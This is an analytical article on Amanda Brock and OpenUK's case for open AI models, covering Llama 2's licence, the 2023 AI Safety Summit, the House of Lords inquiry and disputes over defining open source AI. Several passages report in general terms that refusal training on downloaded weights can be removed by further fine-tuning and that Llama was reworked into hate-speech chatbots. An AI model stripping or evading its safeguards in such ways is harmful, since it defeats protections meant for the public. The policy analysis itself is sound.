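# Amanda Brock on open-source AI and UK policy

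## Amanda Brock, OpenUK and the release of Llama 2, to July 2023

Amanda Brock is a lawyer and the chief executive of OpenUK, the industry body for open source software, open hardware and open data in the United Kingdom. Open source software is software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Since 2023 Brock has argued publicly that artificial intelligence should be treated similarly, with companies releasing their models for others to run and modify instead of selling access to systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Her case took shape in July 2023, when OpenUK backed the release of Llama 2, a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply) from Meta, the owner of Facebook. In the same statement, OpenUK said that Llama 2 was not open source.

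Brock came to AI from internet and software law. According to the biography in OpenUK's *State of Open* (2023), she has about 25 years' experience as a lawyer and spent five of them, from 2008, as general counsel of Canonical, where she set up the legal department. Canonical makes Ubuntu, a widely used Linux operating system. She also edited *Open Source Law, Policy and Practice*, whose second edition Oxford University Press published in 2022. The OECD's *Amanda Brock* profile also lists an honorary professorship at Bristol and advisory seats at several companies, including FerretDB, which makes an open source database.

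She also sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, the long-standing test of whether a software licence counts as open source. Individual members elected her, and the Open Source Initiative's archived *OSI Board of Directors* lists her term as April 2022 to March 2024. She served about 15 months of it before the board accepted her resignation on 21 July 2023. The minutes record no reason (Open Source Initiative, 2023).

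### OpenUK's remit and money

OpenUK is a not-for-profit company that does policy work, research and education, and runs events. It has no conventional corporate membership and says it focuses on the developers, founders and managers in Britain who work on open source, many of them from home and for foreign employers. It is funded by sponsorship, grants and donations, which it says come from businesses, philanthropic bodies and the public sector.

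GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, and the cloud company Civo helped fund the 2023 report, and the law firm Fieldfisher gave help in kind. In July 2026 OpenUK named Arm, GitHub, Google, Linaro, Microsoft and Red Hat as its general sponsors. Meta was not among them, though the 2026 list is only a rough guide to who was paying in 2023. OpenUK's sponsors mostly gain from wider use of open source software, but they are not simply a lobby for open models. Google and Microsoft depend heavily on open source software and also sell access to closed models, whose weights their developers do not release. OpenUK says that its sponsors neither approve nor disapprove its content.

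In its *written evidence (LLM0115)* to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, sent later in 2023, OpenUK said that open source accounted for 27% of the value the British technology sector added to the economy in 2022. OpenUK based this figure on its own survey, which drew 244 responses from the UK. It took the average share of revenue that technology and professional-services respondents attributed to open source and applied it to a government estimate of £50.71 billion for the sector. Its researchers rated their confidence in the result "medium-low" and warned that the sample did not represent the economy, but OpenUK left the warning out of its evidence to the Lords.

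### What an open source licence does

Copyright covers code from the moment somebody writes it, so nobody else may copy or change it without permission. An open source licence grants everyone that permission in advance, usually on light conditions such as crediting the author, and disclaims the author's liability as far as the law allows. The Open Source Initiative approves licences that meet its Open Source Definition. Two points in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* bear on Llama 2. Point 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group, and point 6 forbids restricting the field in which people use the program.

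Point 6 exists because nobody can foresee what a piece of software will turn out to be useful for. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* gives the example of Linux, which ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. A user who has to ask permission for each new purpose depends on the owner's goodwill.

A company that releases its code as open source cannot give it to hospitals and hobbyists while withholding it from its largest rival. A firm that publishes a database under an open source licence, for example, cannot stop a bigger cloud company from selling the same database as a service. OpenUK told the Lords that companies that distribute open source software equip their competitors with their own innovation, which is "Not a choice lightly made." But the rule against excluding anyone also benefits these companies, because outsiders will build a business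 on someone else's code, and send back fixes and improvements, if they know that the owner cannot later shut them out.

### The parts of an AI model

The license for ordinary software covers the source code, which people can read. An AI model has several parts, and its developer can release some and keep others.

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and nobody can run the model without them. Anyone who has them and a suitable computer can use the model without going through the developer, and can adapt it by training it a little further, which engineers call fine-tuning. Even with the weights, nobody can tell from billions of numbers why a model gave a particular answer. Stefano Maffulli, then the executive director of the Open Source Initiative, wrote in a chapter for OpenUK that AI systems contain new kinds of artefact to which copyright may not apply. Weights are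 the most obvious example of these, and if copyright does not protect them, a licence that relies on copyright gives the developer little control over their use.

Some of the code runs the model and some trains it, and existing open source licences suit all of it. A recipient with only the code would have to repeat the training to use the model, and in 2023 a single training run could cost millions of dollars.

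Training data would let outsiders see what a model learned from, look for bias and try to rebuild the model. It is also the hardest part for developers to release, because it often contains personal information and other people's copyrighted works, which the developer has no right to license. Documentation can describe the data and the training method even if the developer withholds the data. It is the easiest part to publish, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

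A company can call a model "open" after releasing any of several combinations of its components. OpenUK speaks of "shades" of openness and uses "open innovation" for technology that a company shares publicly under a licence too restrictive to be open source.

### "Show me the money"

OpenUK published its report on openness and AI on 13 July 2023, five days before the release of Llama 2. In her introduction, "Show me the money", Brock wrote that the title had changed during the work from "Open Source AI" to "AI Openness" because contributors kept raising data, standards and hardware as well as software.

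In the introduction, she argues from history that programmers in the early university groups shared code freely, but legislators then extended copyright to software, which put essential technology "in the hands of a few". Programmers created open source to correct this. She wrote that governments now face the same choice over AI, which she called simple. They can seek control through transparency, or they can close innovation down and leave AI in a proprietary "black box". She also warned that regulators were struggling to replace the internet laws she had helped to establish almost 25 years earlier, because nobody had imagined what the internet would become.

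Brock's warning about early regulation is stronger than her historical argument, since a large and inventive software industry grew up under copyright, and open source licences themselves rely on copyright for their force. The choice is also less simple than she made it, as two contributors to her own report show. Benedict Macon-Cooney of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, supported openness but noted that it gives bad actors powerful tools, and suggested limiting misuse by offering developers cloud access to the most advanced models. (The dispute over safety became much sharper from the autumn of 2023.) Iain Mitchell, OpenUK's honorary King's Counsel, doubted the transparency argument. He said that the people who build these systems cannot explain an anomalous result, and that "there is no easy answer" to the question of transparency. If he is right, publishing a model helps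 by letting more people test it and look for faults, but leaves its workings largely unexplained.

In an unsigned chapter, OpenUK recommended that regulators mainly govern how people use AI rather than the tool itself, with more care in sectors such as finance that already have their own rules. In the survey behind the report, 85% of respondents supported disclosing the datasets used in training. Forty per cent agreed that open source could settle concerns about who owns AI, while 15% disagreed and 45% took no side. The sample leaned towards people already working with the technology.

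Brock wrote that British leadership in open technology and AI "will lead the UK to the money". The report's evidence is mostly about activity. It cites OECD figures that make the UK the third-largest contributor to public AI projects in 2022, with 4% of the total, behind India on 23% and the United States and the European Union on 14% each. These figures show that British developers take part, but they are little evidence of whether British companies earn anything from it.

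### From the leaked Llama to Llama 2

The report also covers the events that Brock and OpenUK later used as their main evidence. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model under a research-only licence. The model leaked, and the press began reporting this on 8 March. Within about a month volunteers had taught the model to follow instructions and compressed it to run on ordinary machines. Macon-Cooney mentions a Stanford team that used it to build something like OpenAI's GPT-3 for $600. In May an internal Google memo also leaked. Its author wrote "We have no moat", meaning that Google had nothing to stop free models from catching up with its paid ones.

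OpenUK made clear that the memo gave one employee's opinion. It also said that open developers had lacked a large language model until the leak, but in the same report Jennifer Ding of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, describes how more than 1,000 volunteer researchers had already built and published one, BLOOM. The leak does show how fast outsiders improve a good model once they have its weights. But they had the weights without permission, so no company could safely sell a product built on them.

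Meta removed that obstacle on 18 July 2023, when it released Llama 2 free of charge for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* covers the weights, the documentation, and the code for running, training and fine-tuning the model, but not the training data. Licensees may copy, modify and redistribute the licensed materials without paying royalties, subject to three restrictions that an open source licence could not contain.

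The best-known restriction required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its discretion. Brock took this to bind any company that "gets more than 700 million users", and calculated that it would affect only services reaching over 13.5% of the world's 5.18 billion internet users. Maffulli read it the same way and objected, in a comment quoted by Vaughan-Nichols (2023) in *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes*, that it would apply to a start-up that grew as big as Google. Both readings are too broad. The licence counts users in the calendar month before the release date, which Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, correctly gave as June 2023. A company that passed 700 million users a year later did not need a separate licence for that version. This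 helps OpenUK's case in one way, because the clause would not affect any future British success. But it also makes it clearer that the clause singled out companies that were already giants when Llama 2 was released, such as Snapchat with 750 million users and TikTok with a projected 834 million. Point 5 of the Definition is meant to prevent this.

Another restriction barred everyone, whatever their size, from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. A volunteer group building a fully open model from scratch, for example, could not train it on Llama 2's answers. This was arguably the more serious limit for open developers, but OpenUK did not mention it in its statement on release day.

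Meta also imposed an acceptable use policy that banned, among other things, terrorism, malware, spam, defamation and unlicensed legal or medical practice. The Open Source Initiative objected that the policy excluded potentially valuable work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure. The policy's wording is ambiguous on this point, because it lists both under a ban on activities that risk death or injury. Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, told Vaughan-Nichols that the terms were broad and subjective (a mass email might or might not count as spam) and that she had seen no public drafting process. OpenUK viewed the policy more favourably and thought it might influence regulators who were still working out what appropriate use of AI meant.

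### Why OpenUK backed it

In its press release of 18 July, OpenUK (2023) said the licence would not meet the Open Source Definition and that nobody should officially describe Llama 2 as open source. It then joined Meta's other supporters in a statement endorsing "an open innovation approach to AI". Brock called the decision "a no-brainer" and said her board had been unanimous. OpenUK later told the Lords it was the only open source organisation to partner with Meta on the release.

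She gave two main reasons. The first was that OpenUK's remit covers open technology in general, so it could support a release that a pure open source body could not. The second was that the licence, whatever its faults, "provides certainty for those that want to take advantage of Llama 2". Developers had been building on leaked files for four months, so the second reason was a good one, and even critics of the licence partly agreed with it. Maffulli said he was happy that Meta was widening access to powerful systems. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was far more open than other leading language models of the previous few years.

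Brock went further and called the release "a first step towards opening AI", which is harder to defend. The United Arab Emirates had already released a model, Falcon, and OpenUK itself told the Lords that Falcon's licence met the Open Source Definition and allowed no commercial restrictions. So a developer could publish a large model on open-source terms in 2023. Meta had commercial reasons not to. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Robison that Meta wanted to become the default provider and to make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price. Open source is a hard choice for a company because it also equips competitors, but this licence let Meta benefit from outside development without equipping its biggest ones.

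OpenUK's evidence to the Lords stated that Meta's website called Llama 2 open innovation and did not claim that it was open source. But Vaughan-Nichols had quoted Meta in July describing Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source LLM", and the dispute over the term "open source" went on for years. OpenUK was also more guarded about the commercial side in its evidence than in its earlier press release. It warned that a company that attaches commercial restrictions to a model may gain long-term control of the businesses that grow up around it.

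## The case against restricting open models, from the 2023 AI Safety Summit onwards

In the autumn of 2023 the British government considered what people might do with the most capable AI models and whether anyone should be free to download them. On 1 and 2 November it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, promising to cooperate on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

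The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' summaries of eight roundtables held on the summit's first day. The government published them as host, not as a statement of British policy. The group on unpredictable advances granted that open models help research and transparency, but concluded that nobody can withdraw a model with dangerous capabilities after an open release, and that this "merits particular concern". Another group noted how quickly open models can spread between countries. The scientists' group, led by the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wanted people to discuss open and closed release, "but not too heatedly". A group on national policy had open models on its agenda, but its chair's summary did not mention them.

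ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired the group on unpredictable advances. He said his generation of computer scientists had gained a great deal from free operating systems such as Linux, but he now had to ask whether the same openness could work for large AI models, which people might misuse. China's vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, took the opposite position at the summit and called for AI to be available to the public on open-source terms.

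The computer scientist Wendy Hall attended some of the roundtables and found no real consensus. She said the arguments for open source were "a bit like saying anyone can have a gun", but also that a ban would hand all the power to the big companies. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wanted "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way", because start-ups were using it to grow into billion-dollar companies and because he wanted AI to reach developing countries. Wodecki (2023) reported in *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit* that Brock praised his stance. About 150 supporters of open AI, including Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, signed a statement that week calling openness "an antidote, not a poison".

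On 2 November, Brock spoke in London at the AI Fringe, a programme of events alongside the summit. She argued that open models are far more transparent and reduce the risk that many systems will fail together because they all depend on one company's model. She supported the government's aims, but in ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* she said the agreement needed practical detail and asked the government to involve the open source software and open data communities.

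OpenUK had also published an opinion poll on 31 October, the day before the summit. Angert (2023), in *OpenUK shares results of AI opinion poll 2023*, reported that 75% of business professionals thought it important to open up large language models, and 83% thought open models important for transparency and security. Only 35% thought that openness in AI meant speed of innovation, which is surprising because OpenUK's campaign relied heavily on innovation. The announcement gave no sample size, fieldwork dates or question wording, so readers cannot tell from it whether the respondents were representative of British business or what they understood by "open". None of the announced results concerned misuse, which was the main worry about open models at the summit.

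### Are the risks "largely the same"?

OpenUK set out its arguments at greater length in its evidence to the House of Lords, dated 13 November 2023. The deadline for submissions was 5 September, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, so OpenUK may have written much of the evidence before the summit. It told the Lords that the risks of opening up language models are "largely the same as for closed systems". The only two risks it listed were that bad actors may gain access to the technology and that openness may "undermine dominant positions", though many of its readers would count the second as a benefit.

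OpenUK was right about many everyday harms. A model that invents a legal case or ranks job applicants unfairly does so whether its weights are open or closed. The safeguards on AI models in general were also easy to get round in 2023, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, according to its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Lyric Jain, who ran a company that tracks disinformation, told the committee that safeguards were stopping only 15% of disinformation-related prompts.

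Developers have more control over closed models than open ones after release. OpenAI can close an abuser's account, add a filter or withdraw a model, because its users reach the model through its service. Meta can't do any of this to a copy of Llama 2 on somebody else's computer.

Safeguards are also weaker on a downloaded model. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests by changing its weights, and anyone who downloads those weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for a Brussels think tank, that this takes "minimal cost and effort". They added that fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change.

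Google DeepMind similarly told the committee that users can get round any safeguard on an open model and that the spread of capabilities is "irreversible". Google sells access to closed models and so gains from this argument, but the group at Bletchley Park had also concluded that an open model cannot be withdrawn once released. OpenUK answered neither objection in its evidence.

In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child sexual abuse imagery, warned that offenders could download legal image software and produce such material offline "with no opportunity for detection". By contrast, a company that runs an image generator as a service can at least check what people ask for.

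### The marginal-risk reply

Peter Cihon, a senior policy manager at GitHub, which was one of OpenUK's funders, offered a better reply at the AI Fringe than OpenUK gave the Lords. He said he always asks two questions about a possible misuse: how bad would the problem be without AI, and how much does an open release add to what people could already do with closed models and other tools? The answer to the second question is the marginal risk. If a fraudster can already get a convincing email from a closed chatbot, an open model that can also write one adds little risk, even though nobody can recall the model once it is released.

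Marginal risk is a sensible test because it measures how much risk an open release adds to what already exists. But the result changes over time, sometimes in ways that count against open release. An open model adds little risk when equally capable closed models have weak safeguards, but it adds more if closed developers get better at blocking misuse, because it becomes the easiest way to avoid their safeguards. The result also depends on the baseline. A regulator who compares each open model only with the previous one may find only small increases in risk, even if they add up to a large one.

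The test is hardest to apply at the frontier, where there is no earlier model for comparison. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that the government would gladly support open models if they never became any more capable, but he was worried about the next generation. Much of the evidence from OpenUK and its allies concerned the models of 2023, so it did little to address that concern.

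### What one leak can prove

OpenUK also argued that bad actors can generally get hold of innovation anyway, and called the leak of Meta's first Llama model "a key example". If so, keeping a model closed mostly penalises honest users.

The leak only weakly supports so general a claim. It shows that a developer who shares weights with many outside researchers, as Meta had, is likely to lose control of them. It is much weaker evidence about weights that never leave a company's own servers. The committee thought those weights could also escape, through hacking, espionage or disgruntled employees. But a theft may happen late or never, while an open release makes the weights available to everyone on the first day. A thief who wants to profit from stolen weights, or a state that wants to use them, also has reasons not to publish them.

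Delaying attackers is also useful, a benefit left out of the argument that they get everything in the end. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and they think the gap has narrowed since. Companies and governments can use those months to fix the weaknesses that a closed model has revealed.

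The aftermath of the leak also helps OpenUK's critics. The committee noted that users had reportedly turned Llama into hate speech chatbots within two weeks and had evaded take-down notices. These chatbots and the rapid improvements OpenUK praised both came from letting anyone modify a model.

### Many eyes on code and on weights

OpenUK also argued that openness improves security, because "many eyes make bugs shallow". The saying comes from open source software, where anyone can read the code, find a mistake and propose a correction.

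Public code lets anyone look for flaws, but somebody still has to do it. OpenUK itself cited the 2021 security scare it called "Shell4J", evidently meaning Log4Shell, to criticise companies that hide which open source components are in their products. But the flaw was in Log4j, an open source component, and had been publicly visible for about eight years. Volunteers and companies responded quickly once it came to light.

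Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He said the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. This supports Brock's argument about code, but he also said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, so open projects are not the only ones benefiting.

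The argument applies only partly to weights. Outsiders with the weights can test a model more freely than customers of a closed service can, and may discover that it is biased or easy to trick. But they can't fix it by correcting a faulty line of code, because a model's behaviour is spread over billions of numbers. They have to retrain the model and check that they haven't broken something else.

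A deeper difference between Linux and open models is who wants the repair. A security hole in Linux endangers the people who run it, so they install the patch. Someone who uses an open model to write malware is the danger, and will keep the old copy even if the community publishes a safer version within a week.

Brock used the security argument again in 2026, on a podcast recorded at the India AI Impact Summit. According to The American Bazaar, she said that security issues are about software in general and are "universal". She said open source developers "wash our dirty linen in public", while users of a closed AI cannot know what is going wrong inside it. This is a fair point about vulnerabilities, but it doesn't address misuse, where the model works as its user wants.

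Some outside inspection is also possible without a public release. OpenUK mentioned in its poll announcement that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to open their models to the British government for research and safety work. This lets a few official testers examine the models, but it doesn't help a start-up or university that wants to check a model for itself, and the public has to trust the testers.

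### Reliance on a few firms

Brock's point at the Fringe about dependence on one company is better founded. OpenUK told the Lords that a few firms might gain exclusive control of technology that others must pay to use and may not inspect or modify. The Lords committee agreed that a market dominated by closed models would bring "overreliance, single points of failure and concentrated market power". It also quoted Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a maker of open models, who said that weak competition policy had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers".

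A business with its own copy of an open model can keep running it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or has an outage. This makes the business less dependent on its supplier but doesn't necessarily protect it from a flaw in the model. If a thousand British companies built on Llama 2, they would all inherit its flaws. So open models make systems more resilient mainly where people use several different models or have the skill to repair their own.

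### Regulating uses, and who can afford the rules

OpenUK told the Lords, as it had recommended in July, that regulators should concentrate on uses of AI. It added that much of the necessary law already existed, and that "a limited amount of AI specific regulation", perhaps in a code of conduct, would be enough. Cihon also wanted regulation, and argued that it should depend on how risky the use is, not on whether the model is open.

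This makes sense for a bank that uses a model to assess loans, because a regulator knows where the bank is and can fine it, whichever model it runs. It works much less well against anonymous criminals, who already break the law when they attack a hospital and will ignore a code of conduct. OpenUK had already said that open source communities respect the law like everybody else. That is true of most developers, but the people who misuse a model may not be the ones who published it. Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, also doubted the developers, telling ITPro that people working "in their basement" would not be fully transparent with their governments.

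Licence terms have similar limits. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models, although Meta's licence prohibited this.

OpenUK also warned that complex rules would leave "only a few companies able to comply". The committee shared this concern and described a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve particular companies instead of the public. But it noticed lobbying on both sides. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had formed one industry group, while Meta and IBM, which also have commercial interests, backed another that promoted open science.

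Whether a rule favours incumbents depends a good deal on what it requires. A duty to test very large models before release would cost little compared with training them, and would apply to open and closed developers alike. A duty to monitor every user, or to recall a faulty model, would be manageable for OpenAI but impossible for anyone who publishes weights, so it would in effect ban open release.

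### The Lords committee's answer

The committee published its report on 2 February 2024 and took a position between those of OpenUK and its critics. It found "a credible security risk" from the uncontrolled spread of highly capable open models, but thought banning them entirely would be "disproportionate and likely ineffective". Many models would be hosted abroad, beyond the reach of British regulators, as the Royal Academy of Engineering had told the committee.

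The committee wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, without favouring open or closed models, and to avoid rules that stifle low-risk open providers. It also asked the AI Safety Institute, the new government body for testing advanced models, to find ways of tracking models after release and to review how far it is safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. It called for compulsory safety tests on high-risk, high-impact models and said that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be "naïve". The committee agreed with OpenUK's main conclusion that there should be no ban, but did not accept its claims that open and closed models carry much the same risks or that a code of conduct would be enough.

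The committee's chair, Tina Stowell, later moved closer to Brock's position. In a Lords debate, she urged ministers to avoid policies that limit the development of open source AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*.

### Tiered release and the attacks of 2026

Özcan and colleagues proposed a middle course, in which developers would release the weights of an advanced model only after a risk assessment gave credible evidence that the developers could contain its dangers, and would restrict access to more dangerous models. This reverses the burden of proof in Dowden's "very high bar", under which anyone who wants a restriction has to justify it. The think tank was concerned with the most advanced models, so its proposal need not affect most open models, which vary widely in size. Among the ten most downloaded open text generators in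 mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

OpenUK had also asked for different models to be treated differently, and compared a single rule to regulating lorries, cars and bicycles identically. But it sorted models by how open their licences were, while safety depends mostly on what a model can do, so a dangerous model would be no safer under a fully open source licence than under Meta's terms.

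Supporters of tiered release admit that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and that no common standard prevents this. If a Chinese company published such a model, a British rule would restrict British developers but would not stop attackers from downloading it.

Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to ready-made hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models.

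Both sides can use this finding. The agency said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also said that attackers could get the same result from closed models through resold accounts. On Cihon's test, then, open models were not giving criminals something they couldn't get otherwise. But they were helping to make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which matters when many organisations have neglected basic security. An AI company can also trace and close a resold account, while an open model keeps working. The agency did not publish how many attacks used each route, so the share that depends on open models is unknown.

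A week later the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported that two AI models had solved its hardest hacking test. The National Cyber Security Centre called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The result concerns AI in general rather than open models specifically, but it matters here because open models have tended to catch up with closed ones. Once an open model with the same ability is released, nobody will be able to withdraw it.

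In 2024 the committee judged that an AI catastrophe causing thousands of British deaths was unlikely within three years, but could not be ruled out as open models spread. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety. The lack of observed misuse is some evidence about the safety of the models released by then, but very little about the safety of more capable ones.

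Brock has supported safety testing, and in Computing's *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess* she called the Institute's use of open source "a stroke of genius". But she did not directly answer the catastrophic-risk argument in her reported remarks at the Fringe, her response to the Declaration or her 2026 interview. OpenUK did not answer it directly in its evidence to the Lords either, though it came closest when it said that bad actors get access anyway. A direct answer would have to name a capability level at which Brock would accept limits on release, or explain why none exists.

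## Defining open source AI, open washing and the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2026

OpenUK complained in its 2023 evidence to the House of Lords that regulators and open source developers sort software differently. Developers sort it into open source and proprietary, counting a program as proprietary if its licence does not meet the Open Source Definition, even when anyone can read the code. Regulators often sort it into open and closed. A regulator would call Llama 2 open because anybody could download it, while an open source lawyer would call it proprietary because of Meta's commercial restrictions.

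OpenUK expected this confusion to produce bad law. If a legislature exempts "open" models from a rule, a company that still controls who may use its model gets a benefit intended for developers who have given up that control. If a legislature restricts "open" models, those developers face rules meant for such companies. OpenUK compared this to having one law for lorries, cars and bicycles. It also suggested that the law might give greater benefits to releases that are more open, and warned that companies with restrictive licences benefit from blurring the difference.

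This argument depends on an agreed definition of a fully open model, which did not exist in 2023. OpenUK told the Lords that somebody would have to consider each component of a model as well as the whole. But in the same evidence it called Falcon open source simply because it had a standard open source licence, Apache 2.0. That licence sets out who may use Falcon but contains no information about its training data.

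### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published a separate definition of open source AI on 28 October 2024. The organisation started from its older definition's requirement that developers supply source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. It explained in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that nobody had a clear idea what that form was for an AI system.

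The Open Source Initiative's new definition requires a developer to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". It must describe all the data, including any that it cannot share, and say where others can get the rest, even if they have to pay for it. So a hospital could train a model on patient records, keep the records private and still qualify, provided it described them well enough for another hospital to assemble a matching dataset from its own patients.

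Mozilla, the Linux company SUSE and the research group EleutherAI endorsed the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Endorser organizations* also lists Bloomberg and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. OpenUK counted 25 organisations and 170 individuals as endorsers by July 2026. It objected that developers were largely absent and that many endorsers had helped to create the definition.

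Volunteers tested the definition on existing models, and five passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. OpenUK cites the five passes as a sign of how little the definition has achieved, but they came from a trial. The Open Source Initiative says that they are not certifications and that it will not review individual models, so they are weak evidence of how many models would qualify today.

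### Brock's objection and its opposite

Brock opposed the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI before it was finished. In September 2024 she told Williams (2024), in *Why Open Source AI Has No Meaning*, that one definition was hard enough to manage and that a second risked "confusion and undermining" the heart of open source software. She said the community had "fought tooth and nail" against every attempt to restrict commercial use, or even to add ethical conditions, because people adopt open source at scale only when they don't have to worry about restrictions. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, she also questioned whether the Initiative, whose board she had left in 2023, was the right body to write it. She thought maintaining the software definition was enough work for a small organisation.

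Maffulli, of the Open Source Initiative, admitted to Williams that "open source AI" was "a little bit of a misnomer", since a model has no source in the usual sense. But he said that people were already using the term and "We have to deal with it." He added that the European Union had made matters worse by giving open source AI legal advantages, which gave Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, another reason to claim the label.

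Maffulli's argument is stronger. The new definition allows no commercial restrictions, so it keeps the principle Brock was defending, and Meta would have kept using the term with or without a definition. Brock's concern is more persuasive as a worry about precedent. According to *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024), Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, feared that somebody would next produce a "Commercial Open Source Definition" without the troublesome rights. His alternative was to publish a procedure for applying the old definition to AI.

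Other critics thought the new definition required too little. The developer Steve Pousty argued that a model's real source is its code and data together, and that the weights are only the output. The Free Software Foundation, an older campaign group, would not call a machine-learning application free unless its developer released all the training data. It accepted that the developer of a medical model might have a moral excuse for withholding patient records, but would still call the model non-free. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy wrote, in Kühn (2024), *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, that the moment software freedom advocates had feared for decades had arrived. He planned to run for the Open Source Initiative's board on a single promise to repeal the definition.

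The Open Source Initiative replied that laws often let a developer train on data but not share it, so a rule requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche. But Cassel reported that the Seattle institute Ai2 was already publishing the training data for its OLMo models, and that the French company Pleias had released a dataset of more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) under permissive licences. These examples show that fully open models are possible, but not that they can match models trained on everything a developer can find.

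The dispute is partly about which freedom matters most. People can modify a model by fine-tuning it without seeing the original data, which supports the Open Source Initiative's position. But studying a model to find out whether it learned from pirated books, or why it treats one group of people worse than another, may require the data itself. A developer's description of the data is a poor substitute if the developer has something to hide.

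### Open washing and the charge against Meta

Open washing means calling something open source when its licence restricts who may use it or how. It can mislead a customer into breaking the terms. For example, a start-up that believed Llama 2 was open source might use its output to train a rival model, which Meta's licence prohibited. The Open Source Initiative owns no trade mark on "open source", so critics can do little except complain in public. By 2024 *The New York Times* and *The Economist* were covering their complaints about Meta.

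OpenUK had backed Llama 2 as "open innovation" on the day of its release but rejected the label "open source". An organisation can consistently welcome a restricted release and insist on an accurate name for it, but OpenUK was less consistent in its statements about Meta. It told the Lords that Meta's website did not call Llama 2 open source, then wrote in its July 2026 report that Zuckerberg had announced the model on Facebook as open source "and a battle began". Peers trying to understand the term in 2023 needed to know that Meta, OpenUK's partner, was misusing it, and OpenUK gave them the opposite impression.

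The phrase "open innovation" is also rather favourable to Meta. OpenUK classed such software as proprietary in its own evidence, but few readers would guess this from the phrase.

In her introduction to the 2026 report, Brock extended the charge of open washing to governments. She argued that a state is open washing if it adds geopolitical limits to a licence, for example to keep a rival country from using its model, because open source means that anyone may use the result. The argument follows from the rule she had defended against commercial restrictions.

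### "AI openness" and scoring by component

Brock now prefers the term "AI openness", which she said on the 2026 podcast reported by The American Bazaar "covers a multitude of sins". The term includes weights, data, algorithms and licences, each of which may be open, partly open or closed. OpenUK dates the change in terminology to the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 and says it retitled its reports to match, although Brock had already used "AI Openness" on a report cover in July 2023.

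The term "AI openness" is broad enough to avoid the dispute over definitions, but a company could claim it after releasing very little. Researchers have tried to prevent this by scoring the parts of a model separately. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University in the Netherlands divide a model into 14 components and mark each one open, partial or closed. Their index covered 123 models in July 2026, with YuLan-Mini, BLOOM, OLMo 3 and Apertus at the top and Llama, Mistral and Qwen well below. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index instead scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose.

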